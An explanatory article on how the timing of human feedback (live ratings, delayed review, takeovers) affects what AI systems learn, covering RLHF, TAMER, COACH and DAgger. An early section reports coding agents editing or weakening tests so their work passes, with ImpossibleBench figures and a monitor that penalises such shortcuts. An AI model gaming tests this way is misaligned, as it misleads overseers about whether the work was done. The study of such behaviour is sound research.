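# Does the timing of human oversight change what an AI learns?

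## How a human judgement becomes a training signal, and what timing can change

Human oversight of an AI system means having people check, correct or approve what the system does. For example, a safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car, a programmer reads code that an AI wrote, or a paid rater picks the better of two chatbot answers. Developers often store these judgements and train the system on them, so a person's judgement of one piece of behaviour changes how the system behaves afterwards. The person may make that judgement while the system is still working, once it has finished, or weeks later, when the real-world results are known.

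### From a verdict to a number

A policy is the rule an AI system uses to choose its next action, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards actions that earned more reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but after many attempts it settles on a sensible rule.

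Nobody can write such a formula for a considerate answer or a well-built program. A person could supply the number instead, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is usually impractical. The person would have to score every attempt at least once, learning would stall while the system waited for each score, and people find it hard to score consistently.

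Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, gets round this by putting a second neural network between the person and the policy. In the standard recipe Lambert describes, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Evaluators then compare pairs of its answers, and each comparison produces a preference label, which records the answer the evaluator judged better. The second network, called the reward model, learns from these labels to predict how highly people would rate an answer. In the last step, which may come months after the evaluators made their comparisons, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

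The link between labels and scores is normally the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of −2 and −3. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the labels they collected as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the evaluator's choice. If the model scored A one point above B, the penalty is about 0.31 when the evaluator chose A and about 1.31 when the evaluator chose B. The larger penalty leads to a larger adjustment.

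The formula has no term for when the evaluator made the choice or what they could see at the time. A label from someone who read the whole answer counts as much as one from someone who read only the first line. A score reflects whatever the annotator based it on, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) propose treating every judgement as conditional on a "feedback state", which includes the evaluator's knowledge and exhaustion, the information and controls that the interface offers, and the state of the AI system. In their view, current RLHF often fails to model this context. Timing affects a label mostly by changing the feedback state.

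RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and programming, developers also use verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, instead of a human evaluator. People still decide what is checked and when, and the check can go wrong in the same way as a human evaluation.

### An agent that weakens a test

The running example is a coding agent, a language model that works in a loop. At each step, the model reads the task and the history so far, then proposes an action such as editing a file or running a command. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the history. Suppose the task is to repair a billing program that sometimes charges a customer twice. One of the program's tests sends the same payment request twice and checks that only one charge results. The agent's repairs keep failing this test.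 At step 9, the agent edits the test to check only that the program runs without an error. It spends the next 21 steps tidying the code and writing a summary, and at step 30 all tests pass.

Real agents do this. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model of that year, passed 76% of the tasks adapted from real software projects when the researchers had changed a single expected value, and 54% when they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. The Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests. Agents tamper with tests less often on ordinary tasks. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) found that one of its models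 did so in 3.69% of its runs on training tasks.

An evaluator watching at step 9 sees the edit and the failed attempts just before it, but doesn't yet know what the edit will lead to. The agent might restore the test at step 15, or the test might have been wrong in the first place. A rejection at this point applies only to this action and not to the other 29, so it teaches the policy to avoid this kind of edit in this kind of situation. If the agent was correcting a faulty test, the same rejection would discourage useful work. An evaluator who misses the edit gives no feedback on it. Metz and colleagues point out that when people volunteer feedback, a developer can interpret silence as agreement. If the training process does the same here, it will treat the missed edit as approved.

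By step 30, an evaluator who checks can see that the agent never restored the test. An automatic reward based on the tests misses this because it covers only the final state of the program, as the Qwen Team stress, and in the example the final state passes. The reward then applies to the whole run, including step 9 as well as the honest steps. Gui (2026) makes the general point in *Coding or Cheating?* that training reinforces a trick that earns the reward but defeats its purpose, known as reward hacking, just as it reinforces an honest repair. A human who compares only finished products can produce the same effect. If two runs both weakened the test and the evaluator prefers the one with cleaner code, the Bradley-Terry model captures the difference in cleanliness, but the shared fault cancels out.

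A reviewer who reads the full log at step 30 is in a better position, and so is a program that reads it. The Qwen Team ran an automated monitor over the complete record of each training run and cut the reward where it found a suspicious shortcut, typically a search for the published solution. Across three benchmarks, the share of runs that passed using a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% without the monitor to 0.56% with it, while passes without any flag rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same monitor was used to penalise shortcuts and to measure them, so a shortcut it failed to recognise would count as a clean pass. The monitor's judgement came after the work was done, as the test result did, but it covered more of the work.

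A month later, customers complain about double charges. The evaluator now knows that the repair did not work, which was not known at either earlier moment. Tracing the complaint to step 9 takes an investigation, because other people and agents have changed the program since. Without that investigation, a bad mark applies to the entire run and discourages the honest steps too. But if no customer sends a repeated request during that month, the record looks good, and a reward based on it reinforces weakening the test.

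### Five things that "timing" can mean

The word covers at least five separate quantities, and each one can alter a label by its own route.

The most obvious thing timing can change is the delay between an action and the feedback on it. A supervisor who presses a "bad" button some seconds after step 9 may press it during step 11, and the training software must then work out which action the supervisor meant. This is the problem of credit assignment, and much of the work on teaching robots live deals with it. Delay causes this problem only when the software uses the time of the feedback to infer which action it refers to. A reviewer who writes "step 9 was wrong" can do so a week later and still be clear. Sometimes the timing is itself useful information. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) starts from the observation that the moment at which a person steps in to correct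 a robot shows something about what that person will tolerate.

Feedback also differs in whether the evaluator has seen the consequences. Foresight feedback is a rating given before the consequences are known, so it rests on a prediction. Hindsight feedback is given after the evaluator has seen them. The distinction doesn't depend on how much time has passed. Someone who reads the billing agent's log a month later, without hearing of the complaints, is still giving foresight feedback. Hindsight feedback can also come quickly, since a simulation that sends a thousand repeated payment requests could show the consequences within a minute of step 30.

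A third quantity is how long the evaluator has to judge. An agent that stops and waits for approval puts pressure on the person to answer quickly, whereas a reviewer with no deadline can rerun the old test. How long the evaluator has already been working is a separate quantity, because the same person with the same deadline may treat the eightieth log of the day differently from the first.

The last meaning of timing is when in training the labels are collected. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates offline RLHF, which uses preference labels collected beforehand, from online RLHF, in which developers collect more labels as training goes on. Because the policy changes during training, labels on an early version's outputs may concern mistakes that the current version no longer makes, and they cannot cover tricks it has only just learned. Data produced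 by the current version is called on-policy data.

The everyday contrast between live feedback, given while the system is still carrying out its task, and retrospective review, given after it has finished, mixes these quantities together. For the billing agent, a typical version of each might look like this:

| | Watching the agent at work | Reading its log the following week |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after step 9 | Seconds | Days |
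| Consequences | Not even the final test result | The final result, perhaps a first complaint |
| Time for judging | Until the next step | As long as the reviewer likes |
| Time already worked | Grows through a shift of constant watching | Depends on how many logs are waiting |
| Version of the agent | The current one | Possibly an older one |

Suppose a company trains one agent on the judgements in the middle column and another on those in the right-hand column, and the second turns out better. Any row of the table, or several together, could explain the result. The judgements also tend to differ in scope, which is separate from timing. People watching live usually react to single actions, while people reviewing afterwards often rate the whole task. Kaufmann and colleagues note that judging a long stretch of behaviour gives the evaluator more context but makes it less clear which part earned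 the verdict, while a judgement on a single step is easier to learn from but tedious to provide. To isolate one row, an experiment has to hold the others constant. It could, for instance, give two groups of reviewers the same logs and the same deadline, and tell only one group about the complaints.

### Stopping an action and changing the policy

Some oversight never reaches the training data. Coding agents commonly ask the user's permission before they do anything outside a default scope, such as running a command that is not on an approved list, as Gui describes. If the billing agent had to ask before editing a test, a refusal would prevent the edit and its effect on customers. The agent might try something else at step 10, but its policy would not change, so it could make the same request in the same situation the next morning.

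The refusal changes the policy only if someone stores it and trains on it. Kaufmann and colleagues list emergency stops among the kinds of human feedback that can supplement a reward model, but not among those that can support one alone. Ordinary conversation can also provide feedback. The Qwen Team collected exchanges between the company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant, and had a language model mark each of the engineers' replies as approving, neutral or disapproving of the assistant's last action. An engineer who types "no, revert it" to get a change undone also supplies a negative label for training. Excluding the opening requests, the model marked 20.0% of the replies as disapproving and only 3.5% as approving, because satisfied engineers mostly move on to the next request.

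A judgement can prevent harm only if it arrives before the harm does. A user who learns of the double charges a month later is too late to stop them, but that judgement can still train the next version of the agent. An early refusal can both prevent the harm and serve as a training label, but the label is based only on what the user knew at step 9.

The question is whether people teach the system something different when they judge the same behaviour at a different moment and, if so, which of the five differences in timing is responsible.

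## Live ratings: reaction delay and the problem of knowing which action was meant

In the simplest kind of live feedback, a person watches an agent act and presses one key for "good" and another for "bad". The software records which key was pressed and when, but not which action the person was rating. Working that out is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as the agent acts faster. If a person takes half a second to respond, a robot that chooses thirty actions a second will have taken another fifteen by the time they press the key.

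### Learning to predict approval

Much of the research on this problem goes back to TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). A TAMER agent learns a function H(s, a), a small reward model that predicts how strongly the trainer would approve of action a in situation s. It learns H from one person while that person watches. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. If the trainer then presses a key to rate it, the software moves the prediction toward the rating by a fraction of the difference. For example, if H predicted 0.2 and the trainer gave +1, a fraction of one tenth raises the prediction to 0.28. If the trainer presses nothing, H doesn't change, since the trainer may have looked away or left.

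An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up expected future rewards, because a move may bring reward only much later. TAMER uses only the expected approval for the next action. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already taken the long-term effects into account. Someone who disapproves of a move in Tetris, for instance, has seen the gap it will leave. TAMER therefore has to search only the last second or so, rather than the whole history, for the action that deserves the credit.

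In Tetris, it was easy to tell which action a rating was meant for, because the agent placed less than one piece per second and trainers could rate each placement separately. Nine people trained agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game on average by the third game. The best automatic methods of the time eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games to do so.

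### Dividing one press among several actions

Knox and Stone's other test was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to reach the top. The agent chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to rate one action before the next began, so the software had to divide each rating among several recent actions.

It does this with a probability density f(x), which describes how likely a press is to refer to something that happened x seconds earlier. The credit for an action is the probability that the trainer meant that action, which is the area under the curve for the time the action lasted:

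credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = time since the action ended to x = time since it began.

The credits for all candidate actions add up to 1. Knox and Stone set the density to zero below 0.2 seconds, reasoning that people cannot respond faster than that. For Mountain Car, they spread it evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds.

Suppose a press arrives at 5.0 seconds, each action lasts half a second, and the designers assume that delays are uniform between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. The press must then refer to something between 4.2 and 4.8 seconds. That window is 0.6 seconds long, and two actions each cover half of it:

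| Action | Part inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5–4.0 s | None | 0 |
| 4.0–4.5 s | 4.2–4.5 s | 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 |
| 4.5–5.0 s | 4.5–4.8 s | 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 |

If the person actually took 1.5 seconds to react, they were responding to something that happened at 3.5 seconds. Two actions they had no opinion about then share the rating, and the action they meant gets none of it.

Errors like this matter less as presses accumulate, provided that the errors vary. An action the trainer didn't mean to rate will sometimes come just before a "good" and sometimes just before a "bad", and the two roughly cancel. They do not cancel if the trainer is always slow and the agent's actions follow a regular order. If the agent usually brakes and then turns, a trainer who always responds a second late will keep rating the turn when they mean to rate the braking.

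*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested how much ignoring delay harms learning, using a program in place of the human trainer. The program approved whenever the agent moved closer to the exit of a small maze. In one test, its feedback was always immediate. In the other, 30% of the feedback arrived immediately, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late. An agent that added the feedback to its ordinary reward as if there were no delay did better than an agent without feedback in the first test, but not in the second. The paper's own method, which spread each signal evenly over the three possible delays and also learned from the maze's reward, did well in both tests, even though the true delays were not evenly distributed. A rough guess at the delay can therefore be good enough, at least when feedback is never more than two steps late.

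### Waiting to see the pins fall

The original TAMER used a simple linear formula for H, which could not handle raw images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a neural network. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images, and each gave around 1,000 ratings. The software stored every rating with all the actions it might refer to and reused these records throughout the session. The agents overtook their trainers' average score after about seven minutes, and six of the nine ended up playing better than their own trainers. The standard deep reinforcement learning methods of the time learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes.

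Deep TAMER calculates the credits with the same integral but uses them differently. In the example above, suppose H predicts 0.2 for the earlier action and 0.4 for the later one, and the trainer presses +1. TAMER compares the press with the credit-weighted average of the predictions, 0.3, and uses the single error of 0.7 to correct both. Deep TAMER compares each prediction with the press separately, giving errors of 0.8 and 0.6, and weights each error by that action's credit. In TAMER, errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel out. Predictions of 2 and 0 average 1, so TAMER would leave them unchanged, while Deep TAMER would move both towards 1.

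The most informative result was that agents learned better when the algorithm assumed a longer delay between an action and its rating. A player in this game positions the bowler, releases the ball and may then make it spin once as it rolls. Trainers tended to wait until they could see how many pins had fallen, so their ratings came two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. Warnell and colleagues compared two assumptions about the delay, with nine trainers for one and eight for the other. One was a uniform distribution reaching back four seconds, and the other was a gamma distribution that Knox and Stone had given as an example, with an average delay of 0.56 seconds. The uniform distribution worked better because it gives just over half of the credit to events more than two seconds old, while the gamma distribution gives them less than 1%.

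These trainers deliberately waited to see the result, so their ratings were hindsight feedback even though they gave them live. Waiting made the ratings better informed but harder to attribute to particular actions. The agent took about 20 actions a second, so a window of nearly four seconds spread each rating over some 76 actions, which each received little more than 1% of the credit. This does little harm in Bowling because very few of those actions affect the score. In a task where every action counts, such a wide window would blur the feedback far more.

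### A fixed shift and a fading trace

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, handled delay differently. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each press to change the policy directly, without modelling the trainer's approval. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and they treated every press as feedback on what it was doing six steps, or 0.198 seconds, earlier.

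People's reactions vary more than that. MacGlashan and colleagues themselves put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. COACH therefore also keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which older ones gradually fade. At each step the software makes two updates:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(the action taken d steps ago)

θ ← θ + αfe

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that define the policy, π is the probability the policy gives to an action, and the gradient ∇ log π is the change in θ that would make that action more likely. The trace e adds up these changes, and multiplying it by λ, a number below 1, shrinks the older ones. The delay d is the six-step shift, f is the feedback, and α sets the size of the adjustment. A positive press makes all the actions in the trace more likely, especially the recent ones, and a negative press makes them less likely.

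The robot used λ = 0.95 for ordinary presses of +1 and −1, so an action lost half its weight in about 0.45 seconds. If a person takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the action they meant still has about 13% of the weight of the newest action in the trace. This is better than the uniform window in the earlier example, which gave the intended action no weight, but about 39 later actions still get more weight than it does.

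For a special reward of +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier still kept about 70% of its weight. The trainer used a ball the robot had learned to follow to lead it to a cylinder, then gave this reward. One press reinforced the whole approach, and the robot afterwards drove to the cylinder without the ball. The trainer could choose how far back a reward applied, which a single delay distribution doesn't allow.

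Fading traces always give the most recent action the most weight, even when the typical delay is long and that action is almost certainly not the one being rated. *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces* (2025) describes this problem in models of how brain connections change during learning, where an ordinary exponential trace mixes together everything that happens during the delay. The proposed remedy passes the memory of an event through a series of stages, loosely modelled on a chain of chemical reactions, and can keep the timing precise over delays of seconds to minutes. The work concerns models of animal learning, and the method would still make errors if a trainer's delay changed from one press to the next.

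### Praise for getting better

Even if the software always matched each press to the right action, it would still have to interpret the press. TAMER treats a press as a measurement of how good the action is. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people rate an action relative to what the agent normally does, so the same action can earn praise one day and a reprimand another. They call this policy-dependent feedback.

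The researchers tested the idea with online workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog took an unnecessary detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. The dog behaved as described for two runs. In the third run every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the ratings that participants gave its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

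Participants gave this same step a median rating of +24 after watching a bad dog, −18 after a good dog and −23.5 after an alright dog. Tiredness can make people rate less often, but it would not explain why the sign of the rating depended on the dog's earlier behaviour.

COACH represents such ratings with the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

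Q is the total reward expected after taking action a in situation s, and V is the average expected from the agent's current way of acting. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. When the agent nearly always takes the worst one, V is close to 0 and the middle action has an advantage (Q − V) of about +5. Once the agent nearly always takes the best one, V is close to 10 and the middle action's advantage is about −5. The best action's advantage falls from about +10 towards 0 as the agent learns to take it, which corresponds to a trainer who stops praising behaviour that has become normal.

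The dog experiment only partly fits this formula. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, but participants rated it clearly below zero. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those for a good dog that had got worse. Participants may have expected the dog to improve between runs. In 2009, Knox and Stone suggested that trainers probably raise their standards as an agent improves, but they did not test this.

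MacGlashan and colleagues showed that a robot can abandon a correct action after being praised for it if the software treats relative praise as a fixed value. They used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first used a rapid burst of rewards, which added up to a large number, to teach it to stay, and then taught it to drive forward. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this once, and the robot drove off. Suppose the predictions had been 5 for staying and 3 for driving. TAMER treats a single reward of +1 as the value of staying, so it lowers that prediction, and once the prediction falls below 3 the robot prefers to drive. In COACH, by contrast, any positive press makes the action more likely.

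With COACH, the robot learned all five tasks, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned three and kept forgetting earlier lessons. This was more a demonstration than a fair comparison, because one of the researchers did the training and used techniques that COACH was designed to exploit. Faint praise damages what TAMER has learned, but complete silence does not, because TAMER changes nothing when it receives no feedback.

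Ordinary reinforcement learning would treat feedback as a reward to accumulate over time, which causes a different problem. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier findings that agents get into loops that keep earning praise. For example, if a trainer praises every step towards a goal and ignores steps away from it, the agent can earn more by going back and forth than by reaching it.

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) report in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that trainers in several TAMER studies gave plenty of feedback early on and very little later. They also describe an experiment in which the agent was designed to perform worse whenever its trainer's feedback became less frequent. This increased the feedback but made the agent worse. The trainers apparently still had feedback to give and had stopped because they saw less reason to give it.

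### Ratings that drift within ten minutes

More recent work has tried to correct for changing standards. *GUIDE* (2024) lets a person rate the agent continuously on a sliding scale, so that every decision receives a value. Meanwhile, a neural network learns to predict the ratings and supplies them after the person leaves. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) re-examined the ratings that 50 people had given this system in three video games, in sessions of five or ten minutes. The same person often rated nearly identical play very differently at different moments, which makes it hard for a network to learn what any rating means.

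They solved this by comparing only ratings given close together. The software takes ten consecutive clips, covering about five seconds, and turns them into 45 pairs. In each pair, the clip with the higher rating counts as preferred, unless the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, which counts as a tie. A reward model then learns from these labels using the Bradley-Terry formula. If a trainer has become half a point stricter about everything, every rating in the window falls by the same amount and the comparisons stay the same.

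Agents trained with these comparisons did better than agents trained on the raw ratings in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests. Across all 50 people, the method did slightly worse than raw ratings in one game, a treasure hunt. Combining the outputs of all 50 reward models fixed this and gave the best results overall.

Inconsistent ratings could come from drifting standards, lapses of attention or late responses. But Ji and Chen also tried comparing clips from anywhere in the session, and the agents did worse. This points to a change over time, because purely random errors would spoil comparisons between neighbouring clips just as much. The method still assumes that a person's standards hold steady for five seconds, and it does not remove reaction delay, which can be a sizeable part of such a short window.

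### Users who rate an agent while working with it

Rating was the main job of all these trainers. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) collected ratings from people who were also playing a computer game, in which two players move around a shared landscape and collect matching sets of cards. A person typed instructions for a partner controlled by a neural network and could press "good" or "bad" at any time while the partner carried them out.

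The agent had first learned from recorded games between people. Suhr and Artzi then ran 11 rounds, retraining the agent after each one on all the data so far. The whole experiment included 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions. To correct for reaction delay, they subtracted 0.2 seconds from the time of each press. They then added up the presses that fell between the start of one action and the start of the next, and kept only whether the total was positive or negative.

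This gave a reward to 63.1% of actions. Some of the others probably deserved feedback too, since a user may not know whether a turn was wrong until the agent has walked a few steps in the new direction. So if an action had no reward, the software gave it the next reward from the following eight actions, with a few exceptions. This raised the share of actions with a reward to 82.2%. Suhr and Artzi checked 100 instructions by hand and found that about 7% of the rewards were wrong, and that passing rewards back had not increased the error rate.

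The hand check compares live feedback with later inspection on a small scale. It suggests that users pressing keys mid-game, often under time pressure, were right most of the time. It does not show what the agent would have learned from people who rated the same games on replay. Those raters could have paused to mark the exact action, which would remove the reaction delay, but they might also have known how the instruction turned out.

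The agent carried out 66.7% of instructions correctly in the first round and 82.1% in the last. Part of this gain could have come from users learning to write instructions that suited the agent. To test this, Suhr and Artzi redeployed the first and last versions at the same time, without telling users which one they had. The first version then carried out 70.4% of instructions correctly and the last 83.6%. They estimated that users' adaptation accounted for roughly a fifth of the improvement and the training for the rest.

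A second experiment compared several versions of the method over five rounds. Passing rewards back to earlier actions improved accuracy at first (80.3% against 78.1% in the third round), but the simpler version soon caught up. Leaving out all negative feedback did more harm, with fourth-round accuracy of 76.8%, against 81.0% when it was included. Live feedback was also about as useful as the same number of new games between two people, and it cost less to collect. For this agent, including negative feedback mattered more than matching every button press to the exact action. Its actions were visible steps and turns, which are easier to match to a press than the movements of a robot that acts thirty times a second.

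In this study, the share of actions that received positive feedback rose from 44.9% to 60.3% as the agent improved. Workers may have kept giving praise because each instruction was new, so no single behaviour became routine. Pay may also have encouraged them, because they had to give feedback on more than 75% of instructions to qualify for the better-paid group.

### When the hands are busy

Suhr and Artzi's users could stop and watch while the agent moved. A person who has to steer a device and judge it at the same time, as in some kinds of takeover, has less attention to spare. Mathewson and Pilarski tested this in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017), with 13 people and a simulated humanoid robot. One of the robot's arms followed a fixed pattern of bending and straightening, and the other had to learn to copy it. Participants tensed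 and relaxed their right forearm in time with the movement, and an armband turned this into a control signal for the robot. They pressed keys with their left hand to reward or punish the robot.

Individual participants tended to give less feedback when they also had to control the robot. Feedback dropped most noticeably when the robot's arm changed position and they had to adjust their own, and it increased again once the arm was steady. The evidence is modest, since neither the difference in total presses between the conditions nor the difference in how well the robot learned was statistically significant.

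Participants took about 0.66 seconds to adjust their arm after the robot moved. This delay is for a muscle response, not a rating, but it is already longer than the 0.6-second limit Knox and Stone assumed for Mountain Car. If ratings were equally slow, the action a person meant to rate would often have received no credit.

The gaps in the feedback are a separate problem, because they fell mainly at the changes of position, when the person was busiest. TAMER would ignore the gaps and learn mostly from the steady periods in between, so the agent would get the least guidance on handling the changes.

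## Taking over from a robot: early, late and well-timed corrections

Taking control of a robot gives the software more to learn from than pressing "good" or "bad", because it demonstrates what the robot should do instead of only grading what it did. The recording also pairs each human action with the situation the person was responding to, so the software doesn't have to infer which action the person meant. Timing still matters because the recording starts when the person takes the controls, so the moment of takeover determines which situations the demonstration covers.

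### Small errors that compound

Training on such recordings is a form of imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains a neural network to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. A good driver's recordings mostly show a car in the middle of its lane. If the trained policy steers slightly wrong and the car drifts towards the kerb, the car reaches a position that the recordings hardly cover. The policy is then more likely to make another error and let the car drift further.

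*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how errors can compound when a policy imitates an expert. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations an expert meets, and the task lasts T steps. If errors had no effect on later steps, the policy would make Tε of them on average. But an error at any of the T steps can lead to unfamiliar situations in which the policy gets every remaining step wrong, so the worst case grows with T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 errors instead of 0.1.

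Their remedy is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts with a policy trained on expert demonstrations and then repeats three steps:

1. The policy performs the task, errors included.
2. For each situation it reaches, the expert supplies the action they would have taken.
3. The software adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.

This teaches the policy what to do in the situations that its own errors create. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, the policy's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε. ε is the error rate that the best single policy could achieve on the collected situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra penalty grows only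 in proportion to T. If a single wrong action can make a crash unavoidable, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

### Giving the person the wheel

DAgger is awkward for human experts. In its simplest form, the policy drives while the expert turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. Other versions randomly carry out either the expert's action or the policy's at each step, which can feel to the expert like a delay in the controls. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that both can spoil the data, because people steer by watching how the vehicle responds.

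In their alternative, human-gated DAgger, the policy drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes full control, steers the car back to safety and returns control to the policy. The software keeps only the actions from the takeover, adds them to the original demonstrations and retrains the policy.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between, comparing human-gated DAgger with ordinary DAgger and behavioural cloning. Each method started with the same 10,000 recorded expert actions and gained at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, human-gated DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. In tests on a real car with simulated obstacles, its policy never collided or left the road. The ordinary DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the cloned policy collided once and left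 the road six times. These results are encouraging, but the real car was driven too little for them to be conclusive.

Kelly and colleagues add a condition in a footnote: the method is unsuitable where a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it.

### What a late takeover leaves out

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot vehicle that veers off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor takes the wheel as soon as it starts to drift, the recording shows how to steer back from a small deviation. If the supervisor waits until just before the tree, the recording shows an emergency swerve. Human-gated DAgger keeps no data from the drift itself, so the policy may learn to avoid trees without learning to stay on the road. In that case, the vehicle will drift again and the supervisor will have to make another emergency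 swerve.

More takeovers of the same kind would not necessarily help. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a tiny artificial task. At the start, the learner can go right, which is safe, or left, which leads to a bad situation where the expert always takes over and demonstrates the way out. Human-gated DAgger records only the way out. A policy that always goes left and then copies the escape perfectly makes no errors on this data, so training on it does not discourage going left. Ordinary demonstrations that include going right would help, but only if training gave them enough weight.

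In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary skill a robot can lose when it trains on recoveries. They used a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model attempted simulated kitchen and study tasks. For each failure, an annotator marked the interval in which it began, and software picked ten random moments from that interval. A human operator then took over from each moment and completed the task.

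The researchers trained the model on 2,320 of these recoveries. On new failures at the three easier levels of difficulty, it recovered 29.4 percentage points more often than a copy that had received the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. But from normal starting positions, it succeeded 30 points less often than the original model. Mixing ordinary demonstrations into the training reduced this loss to 16.5 points when the robot had 1,200 steps to finish, but under a stricter time limit the loss was still 30.9 points. The software chose when each takeover happened, always around the start of a failure, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of delay.

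### Treating the steps before a takeover as mistakes

The part of the run that human-gated DAgger discards is also informative. If a supervisor lets a robot drive for a minute and then grabs the wheel, most of that minute was probably acceptable and the last moments probably were not. Expert Intervention Learning, the method that Spencer and colleagues propose, uses both inferences. The policy gives every available action a cost Q(s, a), where s is the situation and a the action, and chooses the cheapest. Training adjusts the costs to meet three conditions, where B is a fixed threshold:

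| Part of the run | Condition |
|---|---|
| Robot in control, no takeover soon afterwards | Q(s, a) ≤ B |
| Robot in control, just before a takeover | Q(s, a) > B |
| Person in control | The person's action costs less than any alternative |

The penalty for breaking a condition equals the size of the violation. For example, if B = 0 and an action just before a takeover has a cost of −0.4, the penalty is 0.4, and training raises the action's cost.

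Spencer and colleagues tested Expert Intervention Learning on a real model car, a tenth of full size, with a human supervisor. They counted the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. The car needed 311 expert actions to learn a right turn without collisions, compared with 223 under human-gated DAgger, which does not use the steps before a takeover. But it drove more smoothly, scoring 0.0135 on a measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0217 for the human-gated policy and 0.0114 for the human driver. Spencer and colleagues attributed the human-gated policy's jerky, weaving steering to training data made up largely of abrupt recoveries.

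The 15 steps matched how far ahead the car's planning software looked, which was usually much longer than the supervisor's reaction time. A fixed window works only if supervisors take over after a fairly constant delay. Suppose a car starts to drift 40 steps before it would hit a tree, and the supervisor steps in at the last moment. With a 15-step window, the end of the drift is marked as bad, but the first 25 steps count as good enough, so training reinforces the original mistake. A 40-step window would cover the whole drift, but when the supervisor reacts promptly, about 30 steps of good driving would also be marked as bad.

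Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem when they used Expert Intervention Learning as a comparison in their experiments. They tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. The method worked poorly when they labelled every step in the longer window bad, and also when they labelled all steps not marked bad as good. They settled on a version that counted a step as good only if it fell outside the 30-step window. The resulting policy still crashed or left the road in every test run on a simulated motorway.

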